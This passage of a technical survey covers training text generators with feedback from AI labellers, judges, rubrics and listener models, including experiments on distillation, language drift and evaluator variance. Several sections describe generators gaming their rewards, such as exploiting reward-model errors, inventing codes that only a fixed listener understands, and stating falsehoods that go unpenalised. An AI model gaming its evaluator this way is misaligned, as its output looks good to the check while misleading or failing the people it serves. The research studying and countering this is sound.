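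In the dialogue tasks, model labels worked about as well as human labels or better. People preferred the helpful-dialogue generator trained on model labels to the baseline 63% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 64% of the time. In the harmless-dialogue task, they judged 88% of responses harmless from the generator trained on model labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline. Training a summariser on both kinds of label was no better than training it on human labels alone.

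Human and model labels may lead to different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that summarisers trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, while those trained on model labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question the post had not raised. However, when people scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the scores of the two groups did not differ significantly.

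Cost is the clearest advantage of model labels. A labelling prompt averaged 830 tokens and the explanation 61. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, labelling each pair in both orders cost about $0.06. Google's human annotation service would have charged about $0.67 for a person to read the same 304 words and choose, more than ten times as much. At those rates, 64,832 comparisons, the number OpenAI collected in 2020, would cost about $3,900 with a model and $43,000 with people. Neither figure includes the cost of designing the prompt or of training and supervising annotators. OpenAI spent heavily on supervision, so the real difference is probably larger for carefully made labels.

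### Whether feedback is imitation by a longer route

The large labeller could presumably have written better summaries than the generator it was helping to train. A developer could therefore skip the comparisons and fine-tune the generator on the labeller's own summaries. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. If distillation works as well as feedback, we can learn little about feedback as a method from the gains a stronger labeller produces.

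Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this on general instructions in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They had noticed that in popular open-source training recipes, a generator first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then received feedback from GPT-4, a much stronger model. Any improvement in the second stage might simply come from bringing in GPT-4.

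Both methods used the same set of instructions. For imitation, the researchers fine-tuned a generator on GPT-4's answers to all of them. For feedback, they fine-tuned it on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of them, and had GPT-4 choose between two answers to each of the others. They then trained the generator on these choices with direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one without training a separate reward model. GPT-4 also marked the final test, with the same prompt it had used for the training choices. Using the same judge and prompt should have favoured feedback, because that generator was trained on the preferences that the test measured.

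Training on GPT-4's feedback improved most generators by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for every base model, and when generators were first trained on GPT-4's answers, adding feedback helped little or not at all. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave similar results. Imitation may also cost less. In Lee and colleagues' labelling set-up, each comparison required reading 830 tokens twice and writing two explanations, whereas a summary of the same post would take about 40 tokens to write.

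Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that feedback can only choose among texts that the generator already writes. They illustrate it with a simulated problem of 100 possible answers, in which the stronger model's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the generator's on the 40th. Under a KL penalty, the optimal generator multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. With β at 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the generator used to write the better answer once for every million times it wrote the other, it now writes the better one about seven times per million. Imitation makes the better answer common straight away, because the stronger model supplies examples of it.

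A smaller β would let the generator change more, but the generator could then exploit errors in a reward model trained on few good answers. Direct scoring removes one source of these errors because the judge scores new answers as the generator produces them. Sharma and colleagues did not test direct scoring.

Lee and colleagues' main results do not resolve the objection. Their baseline had been trained to imitate Reddit users, who are weaker teachers than a large language model, and they did not train a generator on the large labeller's own summaries. Their experiment with a labeller of the generator's size comes closer but still leaves some doubt, because the labeller might have been the better summariser. It was a general instruction-following version of the extra-small model, while the generator was a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

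Their experiment on helpful dialogue is much harder to explain as distillation, because the judge and the starting generator were the same model with identical parameters. Imitating its own answers would have taught the generator nothing on average, because those answers were sampled from its own probabilities. Yet after the generator was trained on the judge's direct ratings, people preferred its responses to the original model's 66% of the time. The model must have had some ability to recognise good responses that it was not using when it wrote them. The result comes from one task and one small model, and the researchers give no length-corrected figure.

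A labeller that writes worse than the generator may still make choices worth learning from, even though imitating its writing would make the generator worse. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a weak model on some labelled comparisons and has it label a much larger set. The paper argues that the most advanced models do not always give significantly better feedback than weaker ones.

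A developer training the strongest model available can't use the simpler method of imitating a stronger one. It could pay experts to write examples, but Sharma and colleagues expect feedback to remain valuable when people supply the data, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones. They limit their conclusion to recipes that replace the human labeller with a model and change nothing else. They think feedback from models could still beat imitation if some of the generator's own attempts are very good and the judge can reliably identify them.

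### What developers use now

Recent technical reports describe judges as a routine part of training, and at least one developer doesn't use a separate reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its models of that name, divides tasks by how easily a program can check the result. Rules and test cases supply the reward where they can. For the rest, developers have usually trained a reward model on extensive human labels. DeepSeek instead writes rubrics and has the generator judge responses itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

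DeepSeek also uses distillation. It trains several specialist models with these rewards, then combines their abilities by training the final model to imitate them. It therefore uses feedback first and imitation second, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared the two as alternatives.

Rubrics break a general verdict into smaller questions. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write long, researched answers to questions. A judge scores each answer against a rubric written for its question, marking each weighted item 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a rubric for the beach post gives a weight of 3 to mentioning that this is the man's first date ever, 1 to mentioning that it is tomorrow, and 2 to asking what to bring and do. A summary that mentions the first date ever, describes it only as "soon" and asks just what to bring might get marks of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The reward would be the weighted total, 4.5, divided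 by the sum of the weights, 6, which is 0.75.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on checklists of this sort worked significantly better than training on a judge's overall rating, and that it reduced the need for a large judge. That makes sense if checking whether a summary mentions tomorrow takes less skill than deciding how good it is. The skill is instead needed to write the rubric. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had written an average of 7.4 criteria for each of 402 prompts. The judge, a small commercial model, cost about $12 for a run of 50 training steps, or about a tenth of a cent per response if each step covered 32 prompts with eight responses apiece. The experts' time would be by far the larger expense for a run like this.

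Some developers apply these methods to writing where quality is largely a matter of taste. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained small models to write greetings, and human experts gave the version rewarded by a language model judge the highest average score on every quality they rated. *R2-Write* (2026) uses rubrics for creative writing and reports, and separately checks that a report's statements match the material supplied. In a sample of 100 cases, three models, a mix of commercial and open, applied the rubrics and agreed with people 90.3% of the time on average.

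That encouraging figure comes from a sample of texts all written by one model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that judges did badly when comparing a model's writing with an expert's. Models wrote a section of a real academic paper, and judges compared it with the published section. They preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. Model-written rubrics also scored GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 above the experts. The paper assumes that the published section is better, which won't always be true, but training a generator on these verdicts would do little to make it write more like an expert.

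The remedy in *Aligning Autoresearch* was to adjust the rubrics automatically on a training set of expert-written sections until the rubrics ranked those sections higher. The new rubrics also ranked the human version first on papers outside that set. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large Chinese model, also describes a need for human writing. Its developers combine rules, reward models and judges, and report that optimising on model-generated text alone leads to verbose and formulaic prose. They therefore add responses written by human experts as examples of style. People in these projects label far fewer comparisons than OpenAI's contractors did in 2020, but they still write the principles, the criteria and the examples of good prose.

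## Rewarding a text by what a reader model can do with it

A listener model uses the generator's text to do a task, such as answering questions about a source that only the generator has read, and the generator is rewarded for how well the listener does. Reward models and judges instead rate the text itself.

This method needs questions with known answers and a listener that understands the summary roughly as a person would, but no comparisons between summaries. Much of the research on listener rewards studies what happens when the listener understands the summary differently than a person would.

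### Questions made from human summaries

In *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, Arumae and Liu (2018) made their questions from summaries that people had already written, the few sentences of highlights that came with each CNN news article. A program removed one word from each highlight sentence to make a fill-in-the-blank question. For example, the word removed from "The first vials of an Ebola vaccine should land in Liberia Friday" could be "Ebola", "land" or "Liberia". The training set had about 90,000 articles with an average of 3.5 highlight sentences each, enough for over 300,000 questions without any new human labels.

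The generator was extractive, meaning it only selected which words of the article to keep. The listener, a small neural network, read the kept words and a question and gave a probability to each possible answer. The main part of the reward was the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the right answers. If these were 0.5 and 0.1 for two questions, this part of the reward would be about −1.5. Keeping an extra phrase that raised the second probability to 0.2 would add about 0.35.

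A reader model may find the answer in a jumble of names that nobody would want to read, so Arumae and Liu added three terms to the reward. The first rewarded word pairs that also appeared in the human summary. The second deducted a little each time the generator switched between keeping and dropping words, which favoured unbroken phrases. The third kept the summary near a set length.

Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, extended the method to longer passages and checked how much the answers depended on the text. They gave the listener either no text, the article, or an ideal extract made up of the words the article shared with the human summary. The table shows how often the listener filled the blank correctly on articles outside the training set.

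| Missing word | No text | Article | Ideal extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main word of the sentence, often a verb | 34.9% | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| Subject or object | 24.4% | 43.3% | 48.6% |
| Name | 15.8% | 46.3% | 54.0% |

The reader model could guess more than a third of the main words from the question alone, so rewards for questions about main words depend less on what the generator keeps. Names are much harder to guess. In training, however, neither kind of question was clearly better. Questions about names led to higher ROUGE scores on CNN articles, while questions about main words led to higher scores on Daily Mail articles.

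The listener also did better with a good extract than with the full article, presumably because it had less text to search. People seem to benefit from such extracts too. Arumae and Liu asked online workers to fill in blanks while looking at an article with the generator's chosen words in bold. The workers answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 53.7% when the bold words came from a version trained without the question reward. With human summaries, they answered 87.3% correctly. Arumae and Liu tested each system on only 20 articles, so some of the difference may come from which articles each system was given.

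The same workers answered 52.3% of questions correctly using summaries that a program wrote in its own words. Yet they rated those summaries and the bold extracts equally informative, at 2.14 out of 5, so a reward based on their ratings would have been the same for both systems.

### The summarisation game

An extractive generator can't misuse words, because it only selects them from a source text. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) applies a listener reward to a generator that writes freely. The aim was to model how children learn to speak partly from whether adults understand them. The generator represents the child, and a listener with fixed parameters represents the adult. Both are small T5 language models with about 60 million parameters each, and the listener was further trained on 17 question-answering datasets.

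In each round of what they call the summarisation game, the generator reads a passage and writes a summary. The listener reads the summary and a question about the passage, then writes an answer. A program measures the answer's overlap with the correct one, using ROUGE-L. Since copying out the whole passage would give the listener everything it could need, the score includes a penalty for length:

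score = (1 − λ) × answer overlap − λ × (summary length ÷ passage length)

The weight λ runs from 0, where only the answer counts, to 1, where only brevity counts. Suppose one summary is half as long as the passage and leads to an answer overlap of 0.8, while another is nine-tenths as long and leads to 0.9. With λ at 0.1, the longer summary scores higher, 0.72 to 0.67. With λ at 0.5, the shorter one does, 0.15 to 0. They tie at λ = 0.2, so a small change in λ can reverse which kind of summary the generator learns to write.

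When the researchers set λ to 0, the listener's answers improved, and the summaries became more like the passage and grew from about 50% of its length to more than 70%. No generator in the main experiments learned to copy the whole passage, although one did in a preliminary run. Copying helps here because it is a reliable way to include the answer to a question that the generator hasn't seen. Ziegler and colleagues' generator had also turned to copying, but because its labellers preferred copied text.

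A strong length penalty produced dense, telegraphic text with few function words such as "the" and "of". An earlier test by the same team suggests that this happened because function words lengthen a summary but contribute little to the answer. When the team deleted them from the original passages, the listener answered only slightly worse. In an extreme case, with λ at 0.5, the generator reduced a paragraph about photographs of the Apollo landing sites to "(31 mi) above the Moon."

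The team also tried replacing length with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a text. They used the listener's own probabilities and again divided the summary's figure by the passage's. A word to which the listener gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the surprisal, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. Function words are usually easy to predict, so they add little to the penalty, and leaving them out can raise the surprisal of the next word. With this penalty the summaries kept most of their function words and stayed much closer to the original model's style. The listener's answers became worse than at the start of training only when λ reached 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the length penalty.

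Neither penalty ensures that a summary is true. The Apollo paragraph reports that all the flags were standing except the one from Apollo 11, which had blown over at lift-off. A generator trained with no penalty began its summary by claiming that the Apollo 11 flags were standing, yet received a reward of 0.62. A false statement lowers the reward only if it leads the listener to a wrong answer, so it goes undetected when the question is about another part of the paragraph.

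The game did not teach the generator grammar, although Stöpler and colleagues had hoped it would because the listener answered worse when they scrambled the word order of a passage. The summaries scored no better on an automatic grammar checker, and the generator became no better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The second measure may have been too crude to show progress, because the generator was near chance on it before the game. The runs were also short, at 240 updates.

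Starting with a less trained generator failed. In four runs, the team pretrained a new model on 70 million tokens and then alternated between ordinary next-word prediction and the game. The reward never rose, and the text soon became nonsense. This may be because the listener fails on almost everything such a weak generator writes, so the scores don't show which texts came closest to being useful.

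### Writing for a particular listener

A generator learns to include what its own listener needs. *Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a game based on Dixit, in which a player describes a picture so that some, but not all, of the other players can identify it. The generator wrote a caption for an image, and two listeners then tried to pick that image out of four. The reward was the first listener's accuracy minus the second's, so a caption earned 1 if only the first listener chose correctly, 0 if both or neither did, and −1 if only the second did.

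Both listeners used the same fixed model, but the second received only the top right-hand corner of each image, a blurred version, or a greyscale version. The researchers gave the generator no information about these differences and no examples of good captions.

The captions changed to suit each pair of listeners. One picture showed shoes in the top right-hand corner and a T-shirt elsewhere. When the second listener could see only that corner, the caption changed from "a set of shoes and a t-shirt" to "a t-shirt". Another picture's caption, "the yellow jacket with a black hood", became "a hooded jacket" when the second listener's view was blurred, because blurring hides shapes but leaves colours visible. When the second listener saw only greys, the caption became "yellow".

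Each of these captions is a worse general description, but the reward did not measure that. In a test on ordinary photographs, the generator learned to name only colours, and both listeners became far less accurate. If their accuracy fell from 90% and 85% to 60% and 30%, for example, the average reward would rise from 0.05 to 0.30 because the gap between them had widened, even though the captions had become less useful to both.

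A single listener also shapes the text, though subtraction makes the effect easier to see. If a listener were trained mostly on medical records, it could answer questions from a summary full of abbreviations, so spelling them out for patients would not raise the generator's reward.

### Three ways for language to drift

Captions can also drift away from ordinary English. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguished three kinds of language drift. They used a game with pairs of similar clip-art scenes, many showing children called Mike and Jenny. The generator sees which scene is the target and writes a sentence, and the listener must use that sentence to choose the right scene.

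Structural drift is the loss of fluency or grammar. One generator, trained for reward without a KL penalty, began a caption "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. Ordinary language models assign such text a very low probability, so this kind of drift is easy to detect.

Semantic drift is a change in what words literally mean. Another generator had come to use "tree" for "ground", so it wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. The sentence is grammatical, so the researchers measured this kind of drift with a captioning model, which assigns a low probability to sentences that don't fit the picture.

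In pragmatic drift, a sentence may be fluent and true, but the listener model interprets it differently from a person. One generator wrote "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene it described, but the listener chose correctly. The two models apparently shared a private convention, perhaps that the phrase meant a yellow hat or a darker picture.

Lazaridou and colleagues found no direct automatic test for pragmatic drift, so they estimated it by comparing the training listener's success with that of people who read the same sentences. To show that it could occur without the other two kinds, they had a generator choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every sentence was still correct human English. When training changed only the part of the generator that chose the caption, the listener was right 88% of the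 time and people 92%. When training also changed how both models processed images, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

### Listeners that learn and listeners that stay fixed

A generator and listener develop private conventions most easily when they are trained together, because each can adapt to the other and the reward rises whether or not anyone else can understand the messages. Lazaridou and colleagues trained one such pair without any human language. The listener chose the right scene 98% of the time, while people reading the same messages were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

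Fine-tuning a model's parameters alongside a learning listener made its captions less useful to people, even though the model had written good captions beforehand. Before any training for reward, people using its captions chose correctly 78% of the time. After fine-tuning, they did so 62% of the time, or 69% with a KL penalty.

The alternative is to train the listener on human captions beforehand and keep it fixed. The table compares the two approaches for four generators. The first two could change how they wrote, while the other two drew 20 captions from an unchanged captioning model and learned only which one to send.

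| What training changed | Success with people after training with a joint listener | Success with the fixed listener after training on it | Success with people after training on the fixed listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole generator, with a KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The whole generator, while it continued to learn from human captions | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| A learned score for choosing among captions | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
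| A choice based on how likely the caption is and how the listener should respond | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Three of the four generators did better with people after training on the fixed listener. The fourth did three points worse, which could easily be chance, since the joint experiment collected only 400 human choices per generator. A generator can still learn a fixed listener's quirks, even though the two can't form a convention. All four succeeded more often with the listener than with people, by up to 12 points.

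The gap was only one point for the last generator in the table, which estimates the listener's choice but also favours captions that are likely under the original model. But choosing among captions only works if a good one is already there. Lazaridou and colleagues expected the method to do poorly with general language models, whose samples might not fit the task at all. Sharma and colleagues raised a similar objection to feedback from judges.

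### Why overconfident listeners cause drift

A fixed listener has learned from ordinary sentences, but the generator may send it anything during training. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, examined what happens when the message is unlike anything the listener has read. Their listener had learned from plain descriptions containing only 15 different tokens, and had to pick one of three simple images, such as a red circle among other coloured shapes.

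When the generator could use only those 15 tokens, the training listener chose correctly 99% of the time, and a separately trained listener did so 80% of the time. When the generator could use all 51,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the training listener still chose correctly 98% of the time, but the separately trained listener did so only 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the generator's tokens were now words from the original descriptions.

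The messages worked with the training listener even on images that neither model had seen, so the generator had learned a code specific to that listener rather than memorising its training examples. Wang and colleagues traced this to the listener's poor calibration. A listener should give each of the three images a probability of about one third when a message is unfamiliar. Theirs gave nearly all the probability to one image, so the generator only had to find meaningless tokens that made the listener favour the right one.

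To fix this, they trained up to 30 listeners on different samples of the data and averaged their probabilities. Suppose a string of nonsense leads one listener to give the target a probability of 0.98. The generator's loss is −ln 0.98, or 0.02, which is as low as an accurate description would be likely to get. If two other listeners give the target 0.01 and 0.30, the average is 0.43 and the loss rises to 0.84. "Red circle" might get 0.95 from all three, for a loss of 0.05, so training now favors the plain description over the nonsense.

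This works because the listeners have all learned ordinary descriptions and agree about them, but interpret nonsense differently. As the researchers added listeners, the gap between the generator's success with the training group and its success with new listeners closed. With 30 listeners, 48% of the generator's tokens came from the original descriptions, up from 1%. Running a single listener many times with random parts of its network switched off takes less compute, but it did not help, presumably because the runs shared too many of the same mistakes. Separately trained listeners can also share mistakes, and averaging does not protect against a message that misleads all of them in the same way.

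### Restoring the generator's language during training

Other remedies change how the generator learns. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) alternates training for reward with short periods of imitation. Each round starts by copying the current generator, called the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains with a listener and improves at the task, although its language may begin to drift. It then generates example messages, which the student learns to imitate for a limited number of steps. Finally, the listener adjusts to the new student.

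The idea comes from research on how languages pass from one generation to the next. A learner who sees only some examples picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions. Limiting the imitation should therefore transfer most of the teacher's skill and filter out some of its bad habits. But if the teacher trains for too long before writing its examples, the bad habits are already widespread.

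Lu and colleagues tested the method with a translation game. One model translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both learn only from the quality of the German, so the English can drift from its usual meaning. In earlier work on this game, the English phrase "an old teaching" had come to mean "an old man". The second model can learn to translate such a phrase into correct German, in which case the reward does not penalize the error.

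The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Ordinary training for reward raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Keeping the first model fixed preserved the English but raised the German score by only 5.3. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. After most imitation periods, an ordinary language model found the student's English more probable than the teacher's, which supports the idea of a filter. The repetition also mattered, because the English quickly got worse when the researchers stopped the rounds and went back to ordinary training.

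They compared seeded iterated learning with training on human translations and the game at the same time. In this joint training, a low weight on the human examples allowed drift, while a high weight prevented it but left the German score up to 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning. In a later paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported that joint training could collapse late in a run, while the student from seeded iterated learning gave lower probabilities to human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

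Giving a listener several tasks can also help keep the meanings of messages from drifting. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, proved this for a very simple game. The generator sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The listener reads the message and presses a button. They win if the button matches the shape, and the reward doesn't depend on which message the generator sent.

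Suppose the listener follows the literal message 60% of the time, but the generator sends the right message only 30% of the time. In this game, training changes each model's percentage in proportion to how far the other's is from 50%. The generator's percentage rises slowly because the listener's is 10 points above 50%, while the listener's falls twice as fast because the generator's is 20 points below. By the end of training, the generator always sends the wrong message and the listener always does the opposite of what it reads, pressing blue when the message is "push red", so they win every round. Jacob and colleagues showed that this reversal happens whenever the two starting percentages add up to less than 100.

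A second game swaps the correct buttons. It has its own generator, which starts with the same habits, but shares the first game's listener. At first, the two games have equal and opposite effects on the listener, so the meanings it gives to messages don't change. Meanwhile, each generator learns to send the messages that this listener already tends to follow correctly. Once the generators have learned this, both games strengthen the ordinary meanings. The proof covers models with one adjustable number each and requires the listener to be right more than half the time at the start.

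The team then tested the idea in a strategy game where the generator issues commands, such as building a particular unit, and the listener carries them out. Under one set of rules, the listener began to build spearmen when told to build swordsmen, because spearmen were slightly stronger and this helped it win. Training one listener with three generators, each playing under different rules, reduced such errors. Paired with a generator that had learned only by imitating human commands, this listener won 60.7% of games, compared with 48.4% for a listener trained under one set of rules.

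The listener drifted in this experiment, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a summariser with a fixed listener. Varied questions should still help there, because a private code that answers one question is easier to invent than one that answers many unrelated questions about the same passage.

### Large language models as listeners

Recent work uses large language models that can read ordinary prose from the start. *Less Is More* (2025) trains a generator to shorten documents for a question-answering system. A fixed language model reads the summary, then the question, and writes an answer. Part of the reward is 1 if that answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The other part gives partial credit, equal to twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the two answers. If the correct answer is "by bike" and the model writes "by bike tomorrow",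 the partial credit is 4/5.

A large listener may also know the answer without the summary, in which case every summary gets the same reward and the generator learns nothing from the question. Guessing has a similar effect, as it did with Arumae and Liu's missing verbs. *MaxIM* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about papers and instructs its fixed listener to answer only if the summary contains enough evidence. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1/3, and declining to answer 0, so a random guess among four options scores zero on average. The instruction is still needed because a listener with outside knowledge could score higher by ignoring the summary.

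The generator learns to include the details needed to answer the questions. A labeller comparing two summaries of the beach post can reward a mention of the man's nerves, but a listener can do so only if a question depends on it. Somebody must therefore write good questions or find a way to generate them. Arumae and Liu based their questions on existing human summaries, which limited their generator to what the summary writers had thought important. Stöpler and colleagues used a dataset whose questions people had written for another purpose.

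Some newer methods take the correct answers from the source text. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a generator to summarise the long histories that AI agents need to remember. The method hides blocks of the history, and a fixed model reconstructs them from the summary. A judge then compares each reconstruction with the original. If a block contains four facts and the reconstruction states three, two of them correct, its precision is two thirds and its recall is one half. A length penalty discourages the generator from preserving everything. The method needs no human-written questions, but it rewards recovering details whether or not anyone will need them again.

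A reader model's predictions can also be checked against later events. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) has a generator describe what a learner knows, based on their past answers to questions. A reader model uses the description to predict the learner's other answers, which may include future ones. The reward depends on how well these predictions match the learner's actual answers, so nobody has to decide in advance what a good description should mention.

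*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) uses a reward that doesn't require a correct answer. A model working on a long problem summarises its reasoning so far, and the summary earns a high reward if the model continues from it much as it would have continued from the full text. After training, the summaries kept more of the original content and contained fewer unsupported statements. The reward also favours short summaries, but shortness alone did not explain the improvement, since summaries that were merely shorter preserved the least content and led to the least similar continuations on every task. The reward can't correct the reasoning, because if the full text would have led the model into a mistake, a summary that leads it into the same mistake scores just as well.

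## Whether a more accurate evaluator teaches better

A more accurate evaluator does not always train a better generator. Accuracy should help, because each mistake rewards a text that deserved less and makes similar texts more common. But in Lee and colleagues' experiments on summaries, a much more accurate labeller trained a barely better summariser. Later experiments varied the evaluator more systematically, and in several of them the more accurate evaluator trained the worse generator.

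### Larger judges for story writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied short stories, whose quality no program can check. They took pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 of these pairs agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used this reference judge in place of people to label more pairs for training smaller judges and to rate the generators' stories.

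The smaller judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the generators had 0.6 to 8 billion. All were from the Qwen3 family of open models. At each step, the latest version of the generator wrote two stories for a prompt, and a small judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the program discarded the pair. Otherwise, it trained the generator on the judge's choice with direct preference optimisation.

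Training a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict raised its agreement with the reference judge from 60% of pairs to 83%. With both generators at their best, the one taught by the trained judge led the one taught by the untrained judge by about 260 points on the Elo rating scale, meaning the reference judge would have preferred its stories about 82% of the time. By the end of the comparison, however, the trained judge's generator had fallen slightly behind.

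The next table gives ratings on a single scale for some of the larger models. Each figure is the average of a run's five highest ratings. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

| Generator size | Judge size | Rating with a verdict-only judge | Rating with a reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
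| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

Among verdict-only judges, larger ones always trained the 4-billion-parameter generator better, even when the judge was already bigger than the generator. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter judge with the 14-billion-parameter one added 163 points, equivalent to winning about 72% of comparisons. Across all the verdict-only runs, Raychev and colleagues estimated that doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the generator's size with a gain of 176. The generator figure may partly reflect how well larger generators wrote before training. Both estimates are rough because they come from a few settings with one run each.

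### When the more accurate judge trains the worse generator

At every size, the reasoning judges in that experiment agreed with the reference judge more often than the verdict-only judges did. Yet the generators trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their peaks were 126 points higher on average across all eight. In three of the eight, the difference could easily be due to chance.

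Training a single judge further could also make it a worse teacher. The researchers saved a reasoning judge at several points as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a generator with each saved version. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better generator than the final version did.

Both results compare a judge's accuracy on stories written by people with its usefulness on stories written by a generator. A judge may learn to reason to the right verdict on Reddit stories but misjudge the kind of story the generator is learning to write. Two judges with the same error rate can also push a generator in different directions if they err on different pairs of stories. A mistake about two nearly equal stories does little harm, but a judge that consistently favours empty flourishes will teach the generator to write more of them.

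The reference judge may also have favoured the verdict-only judges for reasons unrelated to quality, since it was a verdict-only Qwen3 model trained in the same way. When the researchers had a larger model compare stories from the two kinds of generator, it preferred those trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The larger model was also from the Qwen3 family, and no people rated the stories.

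The ratings did not reflect at least one serious fault. When the generator and the verdict-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the generator opened with the same line. A judge that receives two stories for one prompt cannot detect that the generator begins nearly all of its stories the same way.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found a similar pattern with reward models, where those of moderate accuracy produced the best generators. It graded the generators with separate, highly accurate models suited to each task. The paper attributes the result to more balanced and stable training, which it infers from how far the generators moved from their starting versions. Reward models that differ in accuracy usually differ in other ways too, so the result doesn't show that a developer should make a reward model less accurate on purpose.

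### Scores that are too close together

Equally accurate evaluators can differ in how widely they spread their scores. Accuracy depends only on the order in which an evaluator ranks texts, but reinforcement learning also uses the distance between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the generator is likely to write, training will be slow no matter how accurate the ranking is.

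For example, three summaries of the beach post might have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The generator writes each a third of the time, so its average quality is 0.5. Evaluator A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Evaluator B scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which reverses the best two.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.00007 | 0.127 |
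| Score minus the average | −0.01, 0, +0.01 | −0.5, +0.3, +0.2 |
| Initial speed at which true quality rises (A = 1) | 1 | 35 |
| Summary that training eventually favours | The best | The middle one |

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and B's is 1,900 times as large as A's. A's scores are so close to their average that A changes the generator very slowly. B quickly makes the worst summary rarer, and true quality at first rises 35 times as fast as with A. (This assumes that training can adjust the probability of each summary separately.) But if training with B continues without a KL penalty, the generator ends up writing only the middle summary, whose quality of 0.5 is no better than the average it started with. With A, it would eventually write only the best one.

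Razin and colleagues proved a lower limit on how long a given improvement takes. The limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a 1,000-fold fall in variance makes it ten times as long. Because training that starts with a small gradient might speed up later, they also showed that low variance limits how quickly the gradient can grow. For a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for each text, they proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only has to give a very high score to one good text that the generator already writes fairly often.

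The variance also depends on the generator. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to summaries that mention the cycling, and another only to those that mention the man's nerves. A generator that sometimes mentions the cycling but never the nerves can learn from the first but not from the second, which gives all its summaries the same score. A generator with the opposite habits will learn more from the second, so no single ranking of the reward models is right for both generators.

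To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter generator with several reward models, using the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. One of the models they trained with was a compressed copy of ArmoRM, which ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were closer together. On a common scale, its scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.63 for a reward model that ranked only 66% of the generator's own texts correctly. Training with the compressed copy raised true quality much more slowly than training with the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, some of those less accurate models even worked better than ArmoRM's own scores, which had a variance of 0.26.

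Variance after adjustment had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true quality after one pass. An average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, while accuracy alone had a negative correlation. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but uninformative, so they illustrate the theory more than they measure how often the problem occurs. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models lost their advantage because true quality levelled off sooner with them and could start to fall.

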